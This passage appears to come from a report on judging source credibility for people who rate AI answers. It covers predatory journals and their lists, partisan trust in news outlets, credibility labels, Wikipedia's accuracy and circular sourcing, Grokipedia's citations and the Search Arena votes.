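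Of the 172 people who answered, 60% called the journal predatory, 15% called it legitimate and 25% were unsure. Medical school faculty correctly identified the journal less often than their colleagues elsewhere in the university (44% vs. 69%). Confident respondents were right more often than the others (66% vs. 38%). Only 22 people reported any training on the subject, and they did not do significantly better.

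People who thought the journal was legitimate pointed to its ISSN, its description of peer review, its named editorial board and its professional look. The first two features barely differ between suspect and legitimate journals in the table above.

Swanberg and colleagues tested faculty only on predatory journals, so a professor who distrusted every journal would have got full marks. The test therefore couldn't measure how often faculty would reject a legitimate journal. Only 5.9% of the people invited took part, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

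Medical students seem to know less. *Predatory publishing in medical education* describes two surveys of them. In one, only five of 263 students thought it was easy to tell the two kinds of open-access journal apart. In the other, 31.6% could identify the characteristic of a predatory journal.

Some authors knowingly publish in these journals. Eighteen people in the Oakland survey said they had published in one or might have. Ten gave ignorance as a reason, six said they couldn't get the article published elsewhere, and six wanted to publish quickly. In Lius's *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*, Jennifer Byrne, who investigates research integrity at the University of Sydney, says many authors know what they are doing. She adds that some can't afford a mainstream journal's fee, and that good papers can appear in questionable journals.

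### The lists mostly cover different journals

Looking up a journal in a list should be quicker than judging its website, but the answer depends on which list is used. Beall ran his list alone until 2017, when it closed after criticism of its transparency and legal threats from publishers. Cabells, a scholarly analytics company, sells access to one list of predatory journals and another of verified ones. The DOAJ relies mainly on information from publishers and regularly removes journals that don't meet its standards.

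Grudniewicz and colleagues show that these lists overlap little. Beall's list had 1,135 titles that appeared on none of the others, and Cabells' predatory list had 10,406 such titles. The two shared only about 230. The DOAJ and Cabells' verified list shared about 980 out of more than 22,000 titles. Only roughly 70 titles appeared on both a suspect list and a legitimate one.

Most of the mismatch therefore comes from journals that are missing from a list. Outsiders can't tell whether the list's owner examined a missing journal and left it off or never considered it. The DOAJ doesn't cover subscription journals, and new journals have to publish for a year before they can apply. A rater who finds a journal on none of the lists therefore learns very little about whether it is predatory.

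Being on a list of suspect publishers doesn't prove that a publisher is predatory either. In 2015 Beall added Frontiers, a well-known Swiss publisher, to his list, and Shamseer and colleagues cite this as an example of a presumed-legitimate publisher being listed.

### Flagging journals by machine

Volunteers can't keep up with the number of new journals, so Acuña and two colleagues trained a machine-learning system to screen them (*Science Advances*, 2025). They used 12,869 journals in the DOAJ and 2,536 that it had removed for questionable practices. The system analyses the content, design and code of a journal's website, as well as patterns in its articles, such as authors who cite themselves unusually often.

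The team then screened 15,191 open-access journals. Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals* gives the numbers for flagged journals and for the questionable ones the system missed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction. These figures are estimates because human experts reviewed only some of the flagged journals.

| | Questionable | Legitimate | Total |
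|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,092 | 345 | 1,437 |
| **Not flagged** | 1,780 | 11,974 | 13,754 |
| **Total** | 2,872 | 12,319 | 15,191 |

Acuña told Beadle in an interview for *AI Helps Spot 1,000 "Questionable" Journals* that the false-positive rate was around 24%. That is the share of flagged journals that were legitimate (345 of 1,437). Statisticians usually use the term for the share of legitimate journals that get flagged, which is about 3% (345 of 12,319).

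The system missed 62% of the questionable journals. A flag raises the chance that a journal is questionable from 19% to 76%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to 13%. Users can lower the threshold to catch more questionable journals, but this also flags more good ones. Acuña recommends using the system for a first screening and having people make the final decision. He has a commercial interest in the system because he founded a company that offers it to research-integrity professionals.

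This system learned from lists, so it learned to imitate the judgments behind them. *Unveiling the Predators* (2026) reviews several similar projects, including some that took their examples of predatory journals from Beall's list, which means his mistakes could pass into the software.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

Suppose a veterinary society in Malawi publishes a small journal on cattle diseases. Volunteers run it from a Gmail account, authors submit by email and pay $40, and the English on the home page has errors. The site has no retraction policy and does not mention digital preservation. The journal shows six of the 13 warning signs, but it may still have two good vets review every manuscript.

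A lack of money could cause all six signs, so they aren't six separate pieces of evidence. Three-quarters of the suspect journals with an address gave one in a low- or lower-middle-income country, compared with a fifth of the open-access journals and none of the subscription ones. Shamseer and colleagues warn that small, new or poorly funded journals can resemble predatory ones, and that a journal's location doesn't make it predatory.

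Bohannon's sting shows that raters would misjudge some journals if they relied on location alone. Of the India-based journals, 64 accepted his paper and 15 rejected it, according to Physics Today's *Science magazine sting investigation finds widespread abuse in open access publishing*. That is an acceptance rate of 81%, compared with 53% for the other journals. But a rater who dismissed every Indian journal would dismiss the 15 that rejected the paper and still trust 93 journals elsewhere that accepted it.

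Mistakes like these would most affect research that journals in wealthier countries seldom publish, and a reward model trained on the ratings could repeat them.

### What a rater can establish in a few minutes

A sensible first step is to copy the journal's exact title and ISSN, because more than half of the suspect journals had names much like another journal's. The rater can then look it up on the DOAJ's own website rather than rely on the journal's site, since half of the suspect journals mentioned the DOAJ on theirs. A listing is evidence that a journal is credible, but weaker evidence than many people assume.

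Checking the editors is probably the best next step. Shamseer's team looked up three editors per journal and checked whether their own profiles mentioned it. Suppose a rater thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a journal is predatory. Based on that study's figures, the chance would rise to about 90% if the editors' connection to the journal can't be confirmed, and fall to about 6% if it can. These figures overstate how well the check would work for a journal in 2026, and an editor in Malawi may have no online profile to find. An editor whose university page lists three other journals but not this one is a stronger warning sign than an editor with no page.

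The home page can also help readers recognise a predatory journal. About half of the suspect journals' home pages addressed only prospective authors and promised quick publication, while most subscription journals' home pages addressed readers. If a single journal covers dentistry, astronomy and farming, its publisher is probably seeking fees from anyone who will pay.

A rater can't learn from these checks whether anyone reviewed the cited article. If the journal is predatory, it is fairest to treat the article as an unreviewed manuscript, which may be right but needs support from another source. Jane's practitioner would have had to find another trial of vitamin infusions. The checks also don't identify the journals that worry Byrne more, which are problematic but look fine and belong to reputable publishers.

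## How far do political views decide which sources look credible?

Raters can look up a journal in an index, but no index of news outlets satisfies people of every political view. In American studies, Democrats and Republicans disagree most about well-known outlets and largely agree that the worst sites deserve little trust. Averaging ratings from both parties tends to cancel their partisan errors, but not any errors they share.

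### Two explanations for the same disagreement

Suppose a left-leaning newspaper reports that burglaries in a town rose last year, and a right-leaning one reports that they fell. Anna, who votes for the left, believes the first paper, while Ben, who votes for the right, believes the second. They may be engaging in *motivated reasoning*, which means reaching a conclusion because it suits one's own side. Or they may honestly hold different beliefs about which paper is usually right.

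Say Anna thinks the left-leaning paper gets 90% of such stories right and the right-leaning paper 60%. If she knows nothing else about burglaries and the papers make mistakes independently, she should put the chance that burglaries rose at

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86.

Ben has the opposite opinion of the two papers, so he should put it at 0.14. They can reach these different estimates without either wanting to defend a side. Anna will also count the story as another probable mistake by the right-leaning paper, and Ben will count it against the left-leaning one, so their opinions of the papers can move even further apart. A growing gap between parties therefore doesn't prove motivated reasoning.

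People can also disagree about a source's motives. In *The intentions of information sources*, Republicans and Democrats read a real scientific finding, such as the share of maternal deaths due to unsafe abortion, and an invented news report that slanted it ("Abortion is killing mothers"). Even when people can see the finding, the intentions they attribute to a source can affect whether they count its report as true.

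### What evidence could separate them?

The two explanations predict different results in some experiments:

| Experiment | If people protect their side | If people act on honest beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Pay people for correct answers | They rely less on their own side's outlets | They keep relying on them |
| Tell people that their ratings will affect what others see | The gap between parties grows | The gap stays the same |
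| Give people new evidence about an outlet's reliability | They ignore it when it is unwelcome | They change their opinion of the outlet |

*The Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* (Peterson and Allamong, 2022) cites two studies in which people could earn money by answering questions about politics correctly. Participants still relied on outlets that shared their politics, which suggests that they really thought those outlets were better. But years of choosing agreeable news may have shaped that belief, and paying for correct answers can't undo that influence.

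*Will the crowd game the algorithm?* (Epstein, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) surveyed 984 Americans on how much they trusted various news sites. Half of them, chosen at random, learned that the overall results would go to Facebook, with the goal of showing more people content from trusted sites. Knowing this did not measurably change how well participants distinguished mainstream sites from worse ones, but it slightly widened the gap between the parties' trust ratings. Raters of AI answers are in a similar position if they know a developer will train a model on their choices.

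*When do sources persuade?* describes an experiment that changed how credible an invented outlet seemed and separately varied the political slant of its opinion pieces. The experiment had a lasting effect on participants' views of the outlet. The change in credibility also somewhat affected how persuasive the pieces were, mostly when the outlet seemed credible and argued for a conservative position. However, views of an invented outlet are easier to change because participants have no long-held opinions of it.

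Researchers have also examined whether thinking more carefully makes people's judgments better or more partisan. Epstein and colleagues cite surveys and experiments in which reasoning made people less likely to believe false political headlines, whichever side the headlines favoured. However, *True, justified, belief?* found that strong partisanship worked against the benefits of news literacy. According to the paper, partisans who examine their reasons for believing agreeable content may become even more committed to it.

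The evidence suggests that honest differences in belief explain much of the disagreement, and motivated reasoning explains some of it. If so, a developer would gain more from giving raters evidence about an outlet's record than from telling them to be impartial.

### Sixty news sites

Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, surveyed 1,010 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 970 through the survey company Lucid. Participants rated their trust in 60 news sources, which included mainstream outlets, "hyperpartisan" sites with heavily slanted coverage of real events, and "fake news" sites that publish blatant falsehoods.

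MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives the average ratings from one survey, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column weights both parties equally.

| Source | Democrats | Republicans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Republicans trusted MSNBC, which many of them considered left-leaning, more than the right-wing site Breitbart, and Democrats trusted Fox News more than the left-wing site Daily Kos. People who cared only about protecting their side would have done the opposite.

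When Democrats' and Republicans' ratings were weighted equally, every mainstream outlet scored higher than every hyperpartisan or fake site in both surveys, except Salon in the first. These equally weighted ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

That figure makes the public look better at ranking outlets than it is. Nieman Lab's *Individually, people aren’t great at judging news sources* (2019) quotes Pennycook and Rand explaining that the public and the eight fact-checkers agreed largely because both groups gave hyperpartisan and fake sites very low ratings. They disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. A crowd like this could help a developer identify terrible sources, but would be less useful for choosing between two respectable newspapers.

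### The penalty for unfamiliar outlets

In 2018, Facebook planned to ask users which news sources they trusted. Adam Mosseri, who ran its News Feed, wrote that the company would "eliminate any data about trust from people who don't recognize a source," according to Nieman Lab's *Crowdsourcing trusted news sources can work* (2018).

Pennycook and Rand found that excluding ratings from people who didn't know a source would make the results much worse. In an early version of their paper, *Crowdsourcing Judgments of News Source Quality* (2018), 30% of the mainstream sites scored below the most trusted fake news site after this exclusion. Rand told MIT News that people familiar with fake news outlets are mostly "the people who like fake news". Everyone else rated those sites lower partly because they had never heard of them.

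Distrusting unfamiliar sites worked well on these 60 because the unfamiliar ones were mostly bad. The list had no category for good but obscure sources, which an AI answer about a Norwegian harbour might cite. The study therefore couldn't show how many such sources people would reject because they didn't recognise them.

In two experiments with 6,042 and 5,068 Americans, Peterson and Allamong had some participants read an article attributed to a familiar outlet, some read the same article attributed to an unfamiliar local or foreign outlet, and others read no article. People preferred to avoid the unfamiliar outlets, but articles attributed to them changed readers' opinions about as much as articles attributed to familiar ones.

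The task may explain the difference. Pennycook and Rand asked people to rate a list of names, while Peterson and Allamong gave them an article to read. The names could matter too. Peterson and Allamong note that people usually find invented outlets fairly trustworthy if they have innocuous names, such as "DailyNewsReview.com". A rater might therefore give an obscure website a low score when asked to rate it, yet accept its claims in a fluent AI answer.

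### What pooling raters can fix

Suppose a developer asks equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing raters to score three sources that all deserve 70 out of 100: a left-wing newspaper, a right-wing newspaper and the Port Ansel keeper's log. Each group gives its own side's newspaper 85 and the other side's 55. Both groups give the log 50 because they have never heard of it.

| Source | Left-wing raters | Right-wing raters | Average |
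|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning newspaper | 85 | 55 | 70 |
| Right-leaning newspaper | 55 | 85 | 70 |
| Keeper's log | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The average rating is right for both newspapers but 20 points too low for the log. More raters would not correct this, because they would only make the average of 50 more precise.

Partisan errors cancel out only if the groups are the same size and their errors are equal and opposite. If 70% of the raters were left-wing, the left-leaning paper would score 76 and the right-leaning one 64. If the groups were the same size but right-wing raters took 25 points off the left-leaning paper instead of 15, it would score 65.

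Balancing a group also requires knowing the raters' politics, and many countries have more than two main political camps. Rand told MIT News that he didn't know whether the American results would hold elsewhere.

Facebook's rule wouldn't help the log either, because if the developer removed every rater who had never heard of it, the only ones left might be people with a personal tie to its keeper. A better remedy is to give raters information they lack. Pennycook and Rand suggest showing people sample content from each outlet before they rate it.

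### Does the outlet's name change what people believe?

Traberg and van der Linden (2022) found that people were more likely to believe misinformation from an outlet that shared their politics, and more likely to reject facts from one that did not. Both liberals and conservatives thought outlets on their own side were less slanted, though the source's slant affected liberals' judgments more. Differences in how credible people found the sources helped explain the effect of shared politics on belief. People may have been honestly inferring what was true from sources they considered credible, but motivated reasoning could also work by making a friendly outlet seem credible.

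Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, found that displaying a headline's publisher made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the headline was. They showed Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Each participant saw either the publisher's logo on a large banner, its web address in small grey print, or no publisher. A second, larger experiment comparing the banner with the small print gave the same result, and the banner did not help Trump or Clinton supporters tell true headlines from false ones.

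The researchers' explanation is that readers have usually already guessed from the headline what they would learn from the publisher's name, because distrusted sites mostly publish headlines that sound false and trusted sites mostly publish ones that sound true. In a further experiment with 2,007 people, the name mattered when the headline did not fit the site's reputation. It made plausible headlines from distrusted sites less believable and implausible headlines from trusted sites more believable.

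This may also explain why Hovland and Weiss found a larger effect in their Yale study. They changed only the source's name, so the text stayed equally plausible, whereas each headline in Dias's first experiments kept its real publisher.

Raters can be wrong to mark down a plausible claim because of its publisher. Dias and colleagues checked 120 headlines from distrusted sites that participants had found plausible. The researchers found that 65 were entirely true and 34 contained some falsehood, but could not determine whether the other 21 were true. A rater who rejected all 120 would have rejected about twice as many true headlines as false ones.

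A trusted name can also make a false claim more convincing. Vaccari et al. (2025), in *Credibility as a double-edged sword*, describe the deceptive practice of attributing false information to reputable sources, which they say researchers have neglected. An AI answer can do the same by accident if it cites a respected newspaper for something the newspaper never reported. The rater's trust in the newspaper is then misleading, and the rater has to open the link to find the error.

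### Putting a label on each source

A developer could show raters an expert score for each source. In a survey experiment, Gallup's *Assessing the Effect of News Source Ratings on News Content* (2018) found that a source rating tool worked across the political spectrum and was especially effective for false headlines that matched the reader's politics. Gallup found no sign that rating some false stories made unrated ones seem more accurate.

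Labels had much less effect in everyday browsing. For *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022), Aslett, Guess and colleagues encouraged a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts a green shield beside reliable news sites and a red shield beside unreliable ones. They surveyed 3,337 people twice and had browsing records for 968 of them. After three to four weeks, they found no average change in the quality of the news people read, their trust in the media, or their belief in popular false claims about COVID-19 and Black Lives Matter.

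Most people had little room to improve, since more than 65% of those with browsing records had not visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before the experiment. Among the 10% who read the least reliable news, the average reliability score rose by 5.4% while the labels were active and by 8.6% in the two weeks afterwards. Aslett and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result is only suggestive.

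Labels could be more useful to raters than to these participants. Many participants spent only seconds a day on Google's results pages, where the shields appeared beside several sources at once, while a rater has to look at a source and judge it. A rater also can't avoid bad sources by sticking to favourite sites, because the AI system chooses what to cite.

Explaining a label may help people accept it. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated the trustworthiness of fact-checks from 0 to 1. A simple flag from experts averaged 0.59, and a note from other users explaining what was misleading averaged 0.63. The notes scored 0.68 among Biden supporters and 0.58 among Trump supporters, so a political gap remained even with an explanation.

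### Do the experts agree with each other?

Labels are useful only if the experts behind them apply a reasonable standard. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser et al., 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 websites. The correlations between sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. After the researchers estimated the many missing ratings, a single overall score could account for 68% of the variation in the data. This suggests the experts share a rough idea of quality, even though they use different criteria.

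However, the sets are not fully independent, so some of the agreement could come from copying. One is a list of unreliable sites that draws on the ratings in another, and a third combines lists from several organisations.

Experts also disagree about where to draw the line between reliable and unreliable sources. NewsGuard used to advise that a site scoring below 60 out of 100 generally fails basic standards, so a difference of a few points can change a site's label. Fox News had a green shield in the 2020 browser experiment but scored 57 in the later NewsGuard data that Lin and colleagues used.

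Judging single articles is difficult for experts too. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, three professional fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49.3% of articles. The average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62. Small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

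Some critics accuse fact-checkers of liberal bias. Agreement among experts can't settle whether the critics are right because, as Lin and colleagues concede, averaging the six sets of ratings would preserve any bias they all share. Pennycook and Rand's balanced average of public ratings is a better check, since Republicans' ratings made up half of it, and it agreed with the fact-checkers about the worst sites. It gives less support to their ratings of mainstream outlets. It put Fox News slightly above mainstream outlets in general, while the fact-checkers gave Fox News 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the *New York Times* 1.00.

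Some scores fit the accusation better than others. The fact-checkers gave the left-wing site Common Dreams 0.03, less than the 0.18 they gave Breitbart. Media Bias/Fact Check, another of the six raters, scored the two sites in the opposite order, giving Common Dreams 0.75 and Breitbart 0.50.

Choosing the criteria also involves judgment, even if experts apply them without political bias. Besides accuracy, NewsGuard's nine criteria include whether a site discloses its owner, labels advertisements and names its authors. The Port Ansel keeper's grandchildren might publish nothing false and still lose points because their page doesn't say who runs it. A rater who sees a low score should check which criteria the site failed before distrusting its claims.

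## How reliable is Wikipedia, and how do readers and raters treat it?

Raters who look up an unfamiliar publisher often land on Wikipedia, and AI answers also cite it directly. Volunteers write it, and anyone can edit most of its articles. Most studies find that the articles are usually accurate but leave a lot out. Their quality depends on the subject and on how many people maintain the page.

### The comparison with Britannica

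In December 2005, the journal *Nature* compared science entries from the websites of Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica. Its news staff sent each of 50 pairs of entries to an expert on the subject, without saying which encyclopedia each entry came from. The experts returned 42 usable reviews, and the staff counted the problems the experts had found.

| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors, omissions and misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
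| Average per entry | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors, such as misinterpreting an important concept | 4 | 4 |

Wikipedia had 32% more problems than Britannica, but one subject accounts for a good part of the gap. A historian who had written a book about the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev found 19 errors in Wikipedia's entry on him and eight in Britannica's. Without those two entries, the totals would be 143 for Wikipedia and 115 for Britannica, a gap of 24%.

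Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded that *Nature* fully retract its comparison of the two encyclopedias. Britannica objected to the claim that Wikipedia "comes close" when Wikipedia had a third more errors. It also complained that *Nature* had not checked its reviewers' criticisms, and that one reviewer had wrongly "corrected" Britannica's spelling of an Italian town. Some reviewers saw only parts of entries. One received just the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and *Nature* counted topics covered in the rest of the article as omissions.

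*Nature* (2006) refused to retract its comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica. It replied that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias in a few cases to keep the lengths comparable, and that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points. Since the reviewers didn't know which entry was which, any mistakes the reviewers made should have counted against both encyclopedias alike.

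That is a good answer to the complaint about unchecked criticisms, because a fair recount would have to check the criticisms of Wikipedia just as carefully. It doesn't answer the complaint about excerpts. If the staff cut Britannica's articles more often than Wikipedia's, they inflated the number of omissions counted against Britannica, and Wikipedia's real disadvantage was larger than the count showed.

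### Accurate but incomplete

*The sum of all human knowledge* (Mesgari, Okoli and colleagues, 2015) reviewed research published up to mid-2011 and listed 15 assessments of Wikipedia's reliability. Nine were favourable, including four of the eight on medical subjects and five of the other seven. Mesgari and colleagues think researchers judged health articles more harshly because mistakes in them can be fatal.

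Many of the studies found more gaps than false statements:

- **American history:** 25 biographies contained four clear factual errors, mostly small.
- **Political science:** thousands of articles on elections and candidates were "almost always" accurate but very often left things out.
- **Surgery:** none of 35 articles on common operations had an obvious error, but 13 did not mention the risks.
- **Medicines:** Wikipedia answered 40% of a set of questions about drugs, compared with 82.5% for Medscape, a professionally edited reference, according to *Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion* (2011). It had few factual errors. Part of the gap is deliberate, because Wikipedia's style guide discourages editors from giving doses.

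The studies disagree most about Wikipedia's articles on medicines. Another comparison, which covered articles on 20 frequently prescribed drugs, found that all were incomplete and many were inaccurate.

A rater can therefore put more trust in what a Wikipedia article states than in what it leaves out. If an AI answer says that a drug has no known interaction with alcohol and cites a Wikipedia article that doesn't mention alcohol, the article is very poor evidence for the claim.

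*Situating Wikipedia as a health information resource in various contexts* (Smith, 2020) reviewed 89 publications on Wikipedia's health content, 47 of which assessed its quality. Findings on accuracy and completeness varied, partly because some studies compared Wikipedia with tools written for specialists. Findings on readability were more consistent. Even the easiest articles required about a ninth-grade reading level, and some required a college level. Smith also writes that nobody had challenged the *Nature* result, but Britannica had disputed it at length.

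These findings also go out of date. McGill University's *Can you trust Dr. Wikipedia?* points out that each study describes a small sample of articles at one moment, and editors may have rewritten those articles since.

### Which articles to doubt

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) looked for places where Wikipedia contradicts itself. The researchers drew 700 facts at random from the English edition and had an AI system search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting statements. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them as inconsistent, which is 3.3% of the 700 (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%).

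Wikipedia's error rate could be lower or higher than the share of contradicted facts. It could be lower because one of two conflicting statements may be right, so about half of the contradicted facts could be false. It could be higher because the system may have missed some contradictions, and an error about something that only one article mentions would not show up as a contradiction.

History articles had the highest rate of contradictions (17.7%), and mathematics had one of the lowest (5.6%). Even the mathematics rate is above the overall rate of 3.3%, so the subject rates seem to have a different base, and their order is more useful than their size. In a separate collection of 331 contradictions from important articles, 54.7% were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date, so dates are worth checking.

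Wikipedia has editions in over 300 languages, and volunteers write and update each one independently. Cappa, Kong and colleagues (2025) note in *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* that the editions contradict each other as a result. A rater checking a claim about a Norwegian harbour could compare the Norwegian article with the English one, but if the two agree, one may be a translation of the other.

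Editors' attention makes Wikipedia more reliable, but it is uneven. In one experiment, a philosopher planted 36 small falsehoods in Wikipedia articles, and editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. Koo's *Complementary and Alternative Medicine on Wikipedia* (2014) reports that 56% of 97 articles on alternative medicine needed substantial improvement, according to Wikipedia's own quality grades. The 97 articles were also shorter and had fewer citations for their length than eight articles on conventional treatments. A page on the invented "tidal cell therapy" would probably have few careful readers to correct it.

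### How an article earns trust

Under a rule called *verifiability*, Wikipedia's editors must be able to point to a published, reliable source for what they write, but they don't have to be experts. As with support, a claim can meet this rule and still be false.

Suppose someone changes the year in an article on the Port Ansel lighthouse from 1926 to 1962 and cites the cottage firm's website. Editors who have put the article on their *watchlist* get a notice. One of them can undo the change and explain why on the *talk page*, where editors discuss the article. The *edit history* keeps every version, so a rater can see who changed the year, when, and whether anyone objected.

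*Adding evidence of the effects of treatments into relevant Wikipedia pages* lists further defences, including automated scripts, filters that check edits, and blocks on people who repeatedly damage pages. Administrators can also protect a controversial page, which limits who may edit it. These defences work best against obvious vandalism. They may all miss a plausible but wrong date with a footnote if nobody watching the page knows the correct one.

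Under the rules, editors also prefer secondary sources, which discuss and interpret original records, and are wary of anything self-published. They might therefore accept a newspaper's mistake about Port Ansel but hesitate over the keeper's log on his grandchildren's website.

### The editors' list of sources

Wikipedia's editors argue about the same sources so often that they keep a summary of the results, which they began in 2018 according to the encyclopedia's own article on it, *Perennial sources list*. The list itself is on the page Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, and a 2024 copy gives these ratings:

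| Rating | Reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | A reputation for checking facts and correcting errors | Editors can normally cite it within its field |
| No consensus | Editors disagree, or the answer depends on the use | Editors decide case by case |
| Generally unreliable | Poor fact-checking, self-published, or written by users | Editors should normally avoid it, and never use it about living people |
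| Deprecated | Editors agreed in a formal discussion to stop using it | Editors may use it for little beyond uncontroversial facts about itself |
| Blacklisted | Persistent abuse, mostly spam links | The software blocks the link |

Wikipedia blacklists sites mainly to prevent spam, so a blacklisted site isn't necessarily among the least accurate. One blacklisted company ran sites that republished material from other encyclopedias.

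Wikipedia editors rate some sources differently depending on what they are cited for. They reached no consensus on whether Anadolu Agency, a Turkish state news service, is reliable for general news, but they consider it generally unreliable on international politics. They accept Amazon as a source for a book's publication date but reject its customer reviews. A rater who reads only a source's label would miss these distinctions.

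A rating can be based on very few opinions. A source usually needs two significant discussions to get onto the list, and a discussion can count as significant with only two or three participants. Contested outlets often attract many more participants.

The list is least useful for niche sources. It had only 880 domains in a 2025 analysis, and according to its instructions, a missing source may be excellent, terrible, or too specialised for anyone to have discussed.

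### When Wikipedia becomes its own source

*Circular sourcing* happens when an editor supports a statement in Wikipedia with a source that took it from Wikipedia. For example:

1. Someone adds to the lighthouse article, without a footnote, that the light went out in 1962.
2. A travel site copies the date.
3. Another editor notices that the date has no footnote and cites the travel site.

The claim now looks verified, although no one has produced any new evidence. One real source of this problem on the editors' list is Answers.com, a question-and-answer site that used to republish Wikipedia articles.

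A rater who suspects circular sourcing can check the Wikipedia article's edit history to see when the claim first appeared. If the claim was there before the cited page existed, that page may have copied it from Wikipedia. If it did, an AI answer that links to both has only one independent source for the claim.

AI-written encyclopedias make such copying easier. Elon Musk's company xAI launched one, Grokipedia, on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of them with the English Wikipedia and found that 56% carried a notice saying they were adapted from it. Some articles without the notice also contained identical passages. Both encyclopedias' articles on an Indian power station contain the same mistake, "Commissioned on 1996", which shows that the text was copied. Yet only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's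 citations went to Wikipedia or its sister sites, so a reader could easily mistake the two for independent sources.

Grokipedia's other citations were weaker on average. These are the shares of all citations that went to sites with three of the editors' ratings:

| Rating of the cited site | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
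| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Triedman and Mantzarlis emphasise that Grokipedia articles were nine times as likely as Wikipedia articles to cite at least one blacklisted site. But Grokipedia articles cite about twice as many sources, so each has more chances to include a bad one. Per citation, Grokipedia was a little under four times as likely to cite a blacklisted site.

Wikipedia's own ratings naturally favour Wikipedia over Grokipedia, and the paper discloses that Triedman works part-time as a contractor for a branch of the foundation that runs Wikipedia. However, Wikipedia also did better on the website scores that Lin and colleagues had combined from several groups of experts. Neither comparison tested whether the articles were true. Grokipedia relied more than Wikipedia did on academic and government sources, and also on social media.

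### Using it without recommending it

Smith's review describes several studies of medical students. In one survey, 67% said they used Wikipedia at a moderate or high rate, though only 21% of the students invited replied. Computer records from another university show that students used Wikipedia in about half of their biomedical sessions, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what students report.

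First-year medical students at Queen's University in Canada edited Wikipedia articles as part of their course. Afterwards, most said they would probably use Wikipedia during their training but would not necessarily recommend it to patients. By contrast, most of the studies in Smith's review that assessed Wikipedia for patients found it suitable, while most that assessed it for medical students did not.

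Students who distrust Wikipedia as a rule may miss out on a useful study aid. In a randomised trial, Canadian medical students who studied from Wikipedia did better on a test soon afterwards than those who used a digital textbook. The trial measured short-term learning, not the accuracy of the articles.

Few readers can judge Wikipedia's accuracy. For example, Wikipedia called Mendeleev the 14th child in his family when he was the 13th, and an ordinary reader could not have detected the error from the page. Mesgari and colleagues report that people's credibility ratings of the same article vary widely. A developer should expect the same from raters who have only the article to judge by.

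### An authority or a guide

Raters can use Wikipedia as the authority for a claim or to quickly check who is behind another source. A rule that makes sense for one use may be wrong for the other.

If an AI answer cites Wikipedia for the year the lighthouse stopped operating, the rater should open the footnote for that particular sentence. If it leads to a harbour authority's records, those are the real evidence, but if it leads to the cottage firm, Wikipedia adds nothing to the firm's own claim.

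The fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study used Wikipedia to find out who was behind a website. An error in Wikipedia does less damage when the rater then confirms the answer elsewhere. But a company has a motive to make the article about itself more flattering, and researchers have studied edits by drug-company representatives to articles on medicines.

### Wikipedia in rating rules and benchmarks

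DeepMind told GopherCite's raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, so an error there could count as good evidence for a wrong answer. Members of the public who vote on AI answers, however, seem to dislike Wikipedia citations. Neither approach helps a rater judge whether an article is right about a specific claim.

Some benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems, rest on an assumption similar to DeepMind's. AmbigQA contains questions that should each have a single answer in Wikipedia, but Semnani and colleagues found that 4.0% of its answers contradicted other text in Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, systems must decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. Of the claims labeled as supported, 7.3% conflicted with another part of Wikipedia and could have been labeled as refuted.

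One Wikipedia article correctly said that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a French title in 1515, but a table elsewhere dated the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. A benchmark that took its answer from the table would mark the correct date as wrong.

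## Do people who rate AI answers reward better sources?

The evidence that voters dislike Wikipedia citations comes from Search Arena, a public website where people compared two AI answers and voted for the one they preferred. The votes also suggest that people favour answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations are associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. There is little sign that voters reward more credible sources. But these voters were volunteers, and the analyses can't show why they voted as they did.

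### Twelve thousand votes

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 24,069 conversations between March 18 and May 8, 2025. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries and asked whatever they wanted. Two unnamed AI systems answered side by side, with clickable links. Users could then vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and did so in about half of the conversations (12,652).

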